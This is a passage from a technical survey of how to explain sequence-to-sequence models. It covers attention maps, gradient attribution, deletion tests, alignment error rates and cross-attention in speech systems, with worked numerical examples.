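# Explaining sequence-to-sequence models: attribution, attention, probing and self-explaining outputs

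## What a sequence-to-sequence model does and what an explanation of it must show

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and produces another as output. In machine translation, the standard case, the input is a sentence in one language and the output is a sentence in another. Speech recognition, summarisation and question answering also fit this description. Engineers train these networks on large collections of examples instead of writing rules for them, so nobody can read the program to find out why a particular word appeared in an output. Explanation methods try to recover some or all of that reason, and they differ considerably in what they recover and in the resources they require.

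### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

The classic design has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each input token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder generates the output one token at a time, using those vectors and the prefix, which is the output generated so far. It stops when it produces a special end-of-sequence token.

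The first neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and they often did badly on long sentences, as Stahlberg recounts in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Cross-attention removed that bottleneck. At each output step the decoder compares its current state s with every encoder vector hᵢ, using a similarity function e, and converts the similarities into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted mix c of the encoder vectors:

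αᵢ = exp(e(s, hᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(e(s, hₖ)),  c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

Stahlberg shows the attention weights for a system that translates "history is a great teacher" into German as "die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer". When the decoder writes "ist", most of the weight falls on "is", so the mix of encoder vectors at that step is close to the vector for "is". The system learned to match words this way by being trained only to translate, which is why attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, though researchers dispute whether they are one.

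Each step yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With x for the source and y for the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library for explaining generation models, gives an example from M2M-100, an encoder-decoder translation model. The model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan". It gave the five Dutch words probabilities of 0.69, 0.28, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.29, which multiply to about 0.013. A product this small is normal, because the total probability is divided among many acceptable translations. However, this translation contains an error, because it uses "zijn", which means "his", for "her".

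Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) describes these models as passing source and output through a single module without cross-attention. The source is the start of the text, and each new token can draw on everything before it. Some serving systems even process the prompt and generate the reply on different machines, so such a model can be seen as an encoder-decoder with implicit encoding. The product formula stays the same, with x now standing for the prompt, but there is no longer a separate table of source-to-output weights for an analyst to read.

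*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general-purpose work, although encoder-decoder models can still have an advantage where input and output are clearly distinct. This shift happened without a careful comparison showing that encoder-decoder models were worse. For *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran substantially more efficiently.

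The text-to-text format lets one sequence-to-sequence model handle any task whose answer can be written as a string, including tasks that do not look like translation. For sentiment classification, the model generates a word such as "positive" instead of outputting one score per class. Sarti and colleagues asked Flan-T5, a text-to-text model, "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", and it generated "yes" followed by the end-of-sequence token. Even a one-word answer therefore requires two predictions, and here the second depended on the "yes" already generated. Because the answer is text, a model's designers can also ask for a reason in the same string, as WT5's designers did.

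### Why this is harder than explaining a classifier

A classifier makes one decision per input, so an attribution method, which scores the parts of the input by their contribution, can return one number per input token. A generator makes a decision at every output token, and each decision depends on the prefix as well as on the source. The result is a matrix. Sarti and colleagues computed this one for the Dutch sentence with a method that uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output probability is to small changes in the input:

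| | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: The | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Source: teacher | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Source: loses | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Source: her | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Source: job | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Prefix: De | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Prefix: leraar | | | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
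| Prefix: verliest | | | | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Prefix: zijn | | | | | 0.26 |

In the column for the wrong pronoun, "zijn", the English "teacher" scores only 0.03, while "leraar", the masculine Dutch noun in the prefix, scores 0.13. The word just before the pronoun scores higher still, but this is weak evidence because the immediately preceding word scores high in every column. The score for "leraar" stands out more because the other two words that sit two steps before the word being generated score 0.05 and 0.08. A reasonable hypothesis is that the model chose a masculine noun and then made the pronoun agree with it, which scores for the source alone could not have suggested.

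The user may also want something other than one column. A developer tracing a wrong pronoun needs scores for words, a lawyer checking a translated clause needs scores for phrases, and a reader of a summary may want to know which sentences of the article mattered. All of these require merging scores. Even a single word can need it, because a model may split "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation", and many methods produce a separate score for every number in each piece's vector. Whether the analyst adds the scores, averages them or takes the largest can change which word ranks highest.

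Explanation also takes more computation. Training a translation model takes one gradient calculation per sentence, while explaining its output with gradients takes one per output word, as Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

### Four ways to explain an output

The most direct approach is to read the attention weights. The model already computes them as it generates output, so the analyst only has to extract them and decide which layers to trust.

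Attribution scores how much each part of the source or prefix contributes to the output. Some methods follow gradients back through the network, and others remove parts of the input and measure how the output probability changes.

Probing examines what information the model's hidden states contain, rather than explaining an individual output. A researcher freezes the model and trains a small, separate classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from those states.

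For a self-explaining output, the designer requires the model to write an explanation along with the result, such as a reason after an answer or an alignment inside a translation.

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call an explanation post-hoc if it is produced after the prediction and built-in if the model produces it together with the prediction. Attention readings, attributions and probes are post-hoc. An analyst can apply them to a model that was not designed to explain itself, and they don't change its output. Self-explaining outputs are built-in. They can change the answer, because the same weights produce both the explanation and the answer, and whichever comes first may be part of the prefix for the other. Including an explanation in the output does not guarantee that it is accurate, because the model predicts it token by token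 like any other text.

A successful probe shows that a model encodes some information, but further evidence is needed to show that the information affects the output. Lyu and colleagues distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses. A translation model, for example, may encode a sentence's syntax tree without using it to translate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. The Dutch pronoun shows how an explanation can be more plausible than faithful. Explaining "zijn" by drawing a line from it to "her" would convince any bilingual reader, since one pronoun translates the other. But if the masculine noun in the prefix determined the gender, this explanation is seriously incomplete, because it leaves out the influence the developer needs to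 fix.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility because, as Lyu and colleagues observe, people who already knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. An explanation that looks odd may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something odd.

### Deletion tests and simulatability

Researchers who want to test faithfulness mostly intervene on the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of classifiers, defined the two usual deletion tests. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its original prediction and r the rationale, the part of the input that the explanation marks as important:

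comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, and that probability is 0.30 when the marked words are removed and 0.85 when only the marked words remain, comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. The same formulas apply to a generator, with the probability of one output token replacing the class probability and the prefix held fixed.

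On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, attention weights matched human rationales more closely than LIME scores did. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of many small deletions. Attention was the more plausible explanation by this measure, but it did much worse on comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highest-ranked words are removed. The drop was 0.036 for attention and 0.213 for LIME, compared with 0.029 for removing random words.

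That result depends on the deletion test, which has flaws that Lyu and colleagues describe. Words interact, so removing one changes what the others contribute. A sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may drop for that reason alone. Scoring explanations by deletion also favors methods that work by deletion, such as LIME.

Li and colleagues measured how much the second flaw matters in translation. They kept only the source word and the prefix word that an explanation ranked highest, and checked how well the translation model's own choice of word could still be predicted. They scored this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For German to English, with attention as the explanation, the original model scored 196.9 with everything else masked, while proxy models trained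 from scratch on such reduced inputs scored 13.8. In two of three larger experiments, attention scored better than gradients under masking but worse with trained proxies. A weakness of the proxy is that it is a different network from the one under study.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict what the explained model will output. The usual measure is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. The main problem with this measure is label leakage, where the explanation gives away the output, in the extreme case by just repeating it. For example, if a written reason for a verdict on two sentences contains the word "not", the verdict is probably "contradiction", and an observer can score well by spotting that word without learning anything about how the model works.

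### Word alignment and translation quality

Translation offers a further check, because people can say which word translates which. A word alignment is a set of links from source words to output words, and an analyst can derive one from attribution scores by linking each output word to its highest-scoring source word. Annotators prepare a reference with sure links S and possible links P, where P includes S. For a predicted set A, the alignment error rate is

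AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

In the earlier example, "history is a great teacher", the annotators might mark five sure links (history–Geschichte, is–ist, a–ein, great–großer, teacher–Lehrer) and one possible link, history–die, since the German article has no English counterpart. If a method links all six German words and makes only one mistake, linking "ein" to "teacher", then A has six links, of which four are sure and five are at least possible. AER is therefore 1 − (4 + 5)/(6 + 5), or about 18 percent.

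When annotators do not distinguish between sure and possible links, AER equals one minus F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) gives the short derivation. *WSPAlign* (2023) treats AER as a secondary measure on the grounds that it unduly favours precision over recall.

The larger problem for explanations is that AER measures agreement with people. Li and colleagues compared it with their perplexity test on three datasets. The two measures ranked the explanation methods identically on two of them. On the third, a large Chinese–English task, attention did better than gradient size on AER (42.1 against 49.3 percent) but worse on perplexity (27.3 against 16.5). AER also skips output words that have no source counterpart, such as "as a result of" where the Chinese places two facts side by side. Such words made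 up 4.7 to 9.2 percent of the three test sets, and they are among the words a user might most want explained.

BLEU measures the translation itself, and it matters here because some explanation methods make the output worse. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe the calculation. For each length n from one to four, one takes the share pₙ of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a human reference. Repeats count only as often as the reference contains them, so "the the the" scores two out of three against a reference with two occurrences of "the". On the 0 to 100 scale,

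BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where the brevity penalty BP is 1 unless the output, of length c, is shorter than the reference, of length r; then it is e^(1 − r/c).

Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with the judgements of English speakers on a Chinese–English sample. That sample compared three systems and two human translators, whose quality probably differed enough to make ranking easy. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), however, cites repeated findings that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgement. Human evaluation remains the gold standard, though *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that evaluators differ in skill, motivation and leniency. A drop of several BLEU points after a change to one model is worth taking seriously, but a drop of a few tenths is only weak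 evidence that its translations got worse.

### What an explanation costs

Lower output quality is one of six kinds of drawback, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lyu and colleagues cite some studies in which more interpretable models were less accurate and others in which explanations improved performance, particularly where training data were scarce.

Explanation methods differ in what they require. Some use attention weights, gradients or hidden states, which are unavailable to anyone who can only send text to a model and read the reply. Deleting input words works without access to these internals, if the provider reports output probabilities or the analyst is willing to compare the output texts. Some methods need annotated data, such as part-of-speech labels for a probe or human-written reasons for a model to imitate. Some require retraining the main model, which rules them out for a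 system already in service that its operator cannot change.

Deleting each word of a twenty-word sentence in turn takes twenty extra passes through the model. Calculating exact Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all combinations of the other words, would take over a million passes, because the number of combinations doubles with each added word. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this exponential growth among the method's main limitations. Self-explaining models avoid these extra passes but generate extra output tokens. A forty-token reason after a one-token answer adds forty generation steps, which must run one after another.

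## Reading cross-attention as an explanation in translation and speech recognition

Cross-attention weights are easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether they explain the output. That depends partly on how the model uses the weights after computing them.

### One step of cross-attention

Most current encoder-decoder models are transformers, networks built largely from attention layers. A cross-attention layer multiplies each encoder vector by two learned matrices, which gives a key k and a value v for each source token. It multiplies the decoder's current state by another matrix to get a query q. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the matching entries and add them up) measures how well the two match. With d for the length of the query, the weight on source token j and the layer's output z are

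αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d),  z = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a model is translating the German "die Katze schläft" ("the cat sleeps"). It has written "the" and is about to write "cat". The encoder also supplies a vector for the end-of-sentence token. The numbers here are invented, with d = 4, so that √d = 2, and with values only two entries long:

| Source token | q·k | q·k / 2 | exp | Weight | Value |
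|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| die | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 | (1, 0) |
| Katze | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.61 | (4, 2) |
| schläft | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 | (0, 3) |
| end of sentence | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.22 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 32.9, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The weighted mix of the values is about (2.5, 1.5), and nearly all of it comes from "Katze". The layer then adds this mix to the decoder's representation, which carries information about the prefix.

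An attention map is a grid of such weights, with one row for each output token. In this row, "Katze" would rightly stand out. The end-of-sentence token would have the second-highest weight, although its value is zero and so it contributes nothing to the mix. The map shows the weights but not the values, and this matters a good deal in real translation models.

### From many heads to one map

Each decoder layer in a transformer runs several cross-attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so a decoder with six layers of eight heads produces 48 different attention maps for the same sentence. Analysts usually average the maps within a layer, and sometimes across layers too. To get a word alignment, they then take the highest average weight in each row.

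Anyone reading cross-attention as an explanation also has to decide which output word each row of weights belongs to. When the model has just read "the" and is about to write "cat", the row could belong to either word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, compared the two choices on a German–English transformer. The alignment error rate (AER) was 29.8 percent when rows were assigned to the word just read and 47.7 percent when they were assigned to the word about to be written. Early layers tend to match the source to the word just read, and late layers to the coming word. Assigning rows to the word just read gives the lower error but is less useful for explanation, because it links the source to a word the model has already chosen.

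### Attention maps as word alignments

People have read these maps as alignments since attention was introduced to translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio called their similarity function an "alignment model" and treated each weight as the probability that an output word was translated from a given source word. Their English–French system was a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, with a single set of attention weights. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75.

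"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" shows maps of the attention weights for four sentences. In one, "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", and the weights ran backwards through the English phrase to follow the French word order. In another, "the man" became "l'homme", and the model put weight on both "the" and "man" when it wrote "l'", because the form of the French article depends on the next word. The weight on "man" was therefore useful even though "l'" translates "the". Four sentences are little evidence for a general claim about what attention weights show. Each encoder vector also held information about the whole sentence, mainly the part around one word.

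*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared attention with fast-align, a conventional statistical aligner, in six translation directions. The source word with the most attention matched fast-align's choice for 72.5 to 78.0 percent of words in five directions, but for only 14.9 percent from German to English. In the paper's German-English example, every link is off by one position. The system still translated well. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for the divergence, and they saw one as large under other training conditions. A recurrent encoder can store a word's information in its neighbour's vector, and a decoder trained alongside it can learn to attend to that vector instead. An attention map labelled with the source words would then be wrong in nearly every row, even though the model made no mistake.

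Fast-align makes errors, so Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used 508 German–English sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. They tested two recurrent translators. The first computed its attention afresh at each step and had an alignment error rate (AER) of 60 percent. The second also used information from the previous step's attention and had an AER of 37 percent, close to the 31 percent of GIZA++, another statistical aligner. The second also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 on these sentences against 23.85 for the first.

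The breakdown by part of speech complicates the suggestion that attention closer to human alignment makes for better translation. On average, 54 percent of the attention fell on the aligned source words. The share was 68 percent for nouns and 49 percent for verbs, although annotators had linked both to little more than one source word each. Yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. When it wrote a verb, much of the remaining attention went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the correct choice of verb or verb form.

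Ghader and Monz conclude that attention to context helps the model translate verbs. This is plausible, but their evidence is correlational. Verbs may also be easier to predict from the prefix, in which case the scattered attention might not have helped at all. The data do establish that a departure from the human alignment is not necessarily a mistake by the model.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

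Agreement with human alignments tests whether attention is a plausible explanation. In 2019 several groups debated whether it is a faithful one, mainly using text classifiers. A typical classifier was a recurrent network that combined the word vectors of a film review into a single attention-weighted average, then labelled the review positive or negative.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that processed each word separately.

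In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction when the rest of the trained model was kept fixed. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. Such weights existed for many texts. In one negative review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score stayed at 0.01. A reader shown the substitute weights would have been given a different and implausible explanation of the same output. Hospital discharge summaries that indicated diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights did change those predictions, probably because a few specific words gave the diagnosis away.

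Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in their main recurrent models, which attended to whole sentences, neither changed the predicted class for 84 to 90 percent of documents.

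They then deleted items one at a time, in order of importance, until the class changed, ranking the items first by attention and then by gradients. In every model whose encoder mixed in context from other words, the gradient order needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. As in Jain and Wallace's result with the simple encoder, attention was a better guide when each vector still represented one word.

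Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak correlations but rejected the argument based on substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number will naturally reach the same number from many different weightings. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one.

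They proposed several tests that an analyst could run on a particular model:

- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. On one news dataset this changed F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that classifier hardly needed attention, and altering its weights could prove little.
- Retrain from different random starting points. This shows how much the weights vary without any attempt to manipulate them. For diabetes they already varied widely on negative cases, which makes the substitute weights there look less remarkable.
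- Train a complete second model to make similar predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights moved less far than Jain and Wallace's had.
- Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On film reviews this model reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned for itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those of the adversarially trained model.

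The last result is good evidence that learned attention carries information about which words matter for the task. It's weaker evidence about the original classifier, since a different network makes the predictions. On one of the four datasets, which concerned types of anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

None of this settled the question for translation. Jain and Wallace left sequence-to-sequence tasks to future work. Serrano and Smith pointed out that their test would not apply directly, because a translation model chooses among thousands of words, so almost any disturbance might change its choice.

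### Why the answer depends on the task

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that classifiers were the wrong models for testing whether attention explains a model's output. In a classifier with one input text, the query is a learned vector that stays the same for every text, so attention works as a gate that scales each word's contribution according to that word's own vector. In a translator, the query changes with every output word, so the weights have to select different source information at each step.

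If so, interfering with attention should hurt a translator much more than a classifier. They tried it on recurrent models for both tasks. The film-review column gives accuracy in percent, and the other two give BLEU for English–German translation:

| Attention weights | Film reviews | Multi30k | News Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 90.7 | 31.3 | 12.6 |
| Equal during training and use | 89.9 | 20.9 | 3.9 |
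| Equal during use only | 84.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Shuffled during use only | 85.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The classifier lost a few points, while the translators' performance collapsed. The row for equal weights during both training and use is the fairest comparison, because the rest of the network could adapt. Even then, the Multi30k system lost a third of its BLEU score. In a transformer translator, shuffling the cross-attention weights did some of the worst damage because it nearly cut the decoder off from the source.

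Later work on the adversarial tests supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training like Wiegreffe and Pinter's produced alternative weights for classifiers but not for question answering or natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

These results show that a translation model depends on its attention weights, but not that the source word with the highest weight is responsible for the output. The gate theory also leaves some of Jain and Wallace's findings unexplained. They tested question answering, where the query does change with the question, and found that the average τ between attention and gradients on news articles was 0.20, lower than on film reviews. Some of the disagreement may be noise from ranking hundreds of irrelevant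 words, but the task alone doesn't explain it.

### The case for using saliency instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked why anyone should use attention at all. The goal of most of these papers was to tell a model developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and input saliency methods, such as gradients, exist for that purpose.

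Bastings and Filippova's main argument is that saliency methods take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output probability, while attention weights reflect only one point in it. By that point, each vector may already contain information from other words, and the weights don't show how later layers use that information. Bastings and Filippova also noticed that researchers sometimes judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients, though anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them as the explanation instead.

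They also didn't think that needing less computation was much of a defence for using attention as an explanation. Attention needs one forward pass through the model, while many gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass. The gap is wider in translation, where these methods need a backward pass for every output word. They acknowledged that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. They didn't object to studying what attention does inside a model.

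### Weight on words that carry no information

Cross-attention covers only the source, so it could not have shown any influence of the prefix word "leraar" on the Dutch mistranslation "zijn". However, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that apparent alignment errors in the weights are a sign that the prefix mainly determines the prediction.

One study trained a six-layer transformer on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament and tested it on 508 hand-aligned pairs. Many output words had their highest attention weight on the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. These links make no sense as alignments, and such errors made up 60.6 percent of all errors in the best layer.

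The value vectors explain the purpose of the links. The end-of-sentence token had a value close to zero in every head, so weight placed on it added almost nothing to the decoder. In the "Katze" example, suppose the dot product for the end-of-sentence token were 12 instead of 4. Its weight would rise from 0.22 to 0.94, and the mix would shrink from (2.5, 1.5) to about (0.2, 0.1). The layer adds that mix to a representation of the prefix, so the prefix would dominate. The model can therefore reduce the source's influence by attending to a token with a near-zero value. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model from five random starting points, one run used the full stop instead, which suggests that the network needs some such token but not a particular one.

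They checked this reading by adding a little random noise to the source words, and separately to the prefix, and measuring how much the probability of the output word varied. In their example, the prediction of "gentlemen" after "ladies and" depended heavily on the prefix, and the model also put a large attention weight on the closing tokens. Across the test set, the model put more than half its attention on those tokens for 49.1 percent of prepositions and similar words, compared with 12.4 percent of verbs and 6.8 percent of numerals. This is roughly what one would expect if grammar and the preceding words often settle the choice of preposition, while a number has to come from the source.

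Ignoring the weights on the closing tokens and taking the next-highest source word reduced the alignment error rate (AER) from 47.7 to 39.3 percent. The relevant source word often ranked second. GIZA++ still had a lower AER, at 21.0 percent.

The claim in the paper's full title, that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", is stronger than the evidence supports. The weights, the size of the mix and the noise test are shown to match closely for only one sentence, and the figures by part of speech are indirect evidence. A high weight on the closing tokens also shows only that the prefix mattered, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà had to use gradients to find out which word in it did. Still, the result changes how one should read an attention map, because a bright column over the full stop may mean that the model is making little use of the source. An analyst who wants to know how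 much each source word contributed has to look at the value vectors as well as the weights.

### Cross-attention in speech models

In speech systems, engineers use cross-attention weights to work out when each word was spoken and to help decide when a live translation system has enough audio to continue. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind these uses, that the weights show which parts of the audio produced each word.

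The study covered three encoder-decoder models. The base model has 125 million parameters, transcribes English, and was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech. The small and large models, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. They were trained on more than 150,000 hours of speech. The test recordings came from the European Parliament and included about three hours of English and six of Italian.

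Each model takes in a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. The team produced reference explanations with SPES, a saliency method that groups similar cells of the spectrogram into clusters. SPES blanks out clusters at random, half of them on average, and measures how much the model's probabilities for each output token change. It repeats this 20,000 times and combines the results into a score for every cell. Cross-attention has no frequency dimension, so the team reduced each SPES map to the largest score at each time step.

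They built a second reference by blanking out encoder vectors instead of parts of the sound. Cross-attention works directly on those vectors. If cross-attention differed from the first reference only because the encoder had mixed information across time, it should closely match the second.

Their measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. With attention averaged over all heads and layers, the results were:

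| Task | Model | Match with input saliency | Match with encoder saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | base | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | small | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | large | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | small | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | large | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian | small | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian | large | 0.551 | 0.683 |
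| Italian to English | small | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | large | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Papi and colleagues summarise this by saying that cross-attention captures about 50 percent of input relevance and at best 52 to 75 percent of encoder saliency. Those percentages are the correlations in the table multiplied by 100, not measured shares. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it, which gives the proportion of variation the two maps have in common. On that basis, the overlap is 24 to 40 percent for the input and 27 to 57 percent for the encoder vectors, so "half" is somewhat high.

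The choice of heads and layers mattered more than the size of the model. In the base model, the best single head scored 0.521, and some heads in the first layer had slightly negative scores. Averaging the heads of the last layer gave 0.588, a little better than averaging the heads of all layers. In all three models, the early layers matched the reference poorly.

### If the reference is wrong too

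Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver" reference because nobody knows the true importance of each moment of audio. Errors in SPES could raise or lower the correlations. If SPES correlated at 0.8 with the true importance and its errors were unrelated to attention, a perfect attention map would score only 0.8, and an observed 0.6 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.75. If SPES and attention tended to have the same errors, the correlations in the table would overstate how well attention reflects true importance.

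The correlations also depend on how the SPES scores are processed. On development data, averaging the scores over time and frequency instead of taking the largest lowered the last layer's correlation from 0.582 to 0.466, with no change to the model or its attention, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap between the two columns of the table is also hard to interpret, because the two references come from different procedures. Some of the gap probably reflects mixing in the encoder, but some may arise because one reference is cleaner.

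A deletion test gives a check that doesn't treat SPES as the truth. The team removed the audio that an explanation ranked highest, five percent at a time, and measured how quickly the base model's transcription got worse. Higher scores are better:

| Explanation | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| SPES, one score per time step | 52.9 |
| SPES, full spectrogram | 91.3 |

Attention does about 12 points worse than SPES when both are limited to one score per time step, which supports the main finding. The gap grows to 50 points with the full SPES map, and the other 38 come from frequency detail, which cross-attention cannot express. The test also somewhat favours SPES, since the test and SPES both work by deleting parts of the input.

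There is fairly strong evidence that cross-attention is an incomplete explanation, but only weak evidence for any particular fraction that it explains. The evidence also covers only two languages and conventional encoder-decoder models. Papi and colleagues did not test the newer speech systems built around large language models.

Saving attention weights takes far less time than computing saliency maps. On one graphics processor, running the test set and saving the weights took 2.5 to 6.5 minutes, nearly all of which the model would have needed just to produce its transcripts. Computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours for the base model, which is roughly 650 times as long, three to four days for the small model and six to eight days for the large one. An engineer who only needs approximate word timings therefore has good reason to use attention. Papi and colleagues suggest averaging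 it across heads and layers, whereas timing tools often rely on a single head or layer.

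## Tracing a translated word back through gradients and layer contributions

An attribution method starts from an output word and works back through the network to the input. In an encoder-decoder translator, one route leads through cross-attention and the encoder to the source words, and another through the decoder to the prefix. Gradient methods compute derivatives along both routes. Layer-wise relevance propagation and ALTI+, which came later to translation, split each layer's output among that layer's inputs.

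### Saliency and input times gradient

Let f be the number to explain, usually the probability of the output word or its logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Two simple methods use the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the sensitivity of f to a small change in the input number xᵢ:

saliency: Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

input times gradient: Gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If a model computes f = 3a + 0.1b, with a = 1 and b = 50, saliency is 3 for a and 0.1 for b, because f is far more sensitive to a. Input times gradient is 3 for a and 5 for b, which is the amount each adds to f.

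Translation models are not linear, and there both methods can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example. Suppose x is the strength of the evidence from one source word, and the score for an output word is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If x is 2, the source word accounts for the entire score, since f(2) = 1 and f(0) = 0. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and both methods give the word an attribution of 0. This can easily happen when a translation model is confident, because slightly changing a word that has already determined the output doesn't change the score.

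### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to start from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, move in a straight line to the real input x, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score.

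In practice a program averages the gradient over a limited number of points. Five equally spaced points put x at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the result is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is too low. Twenty-five points give 0.96.

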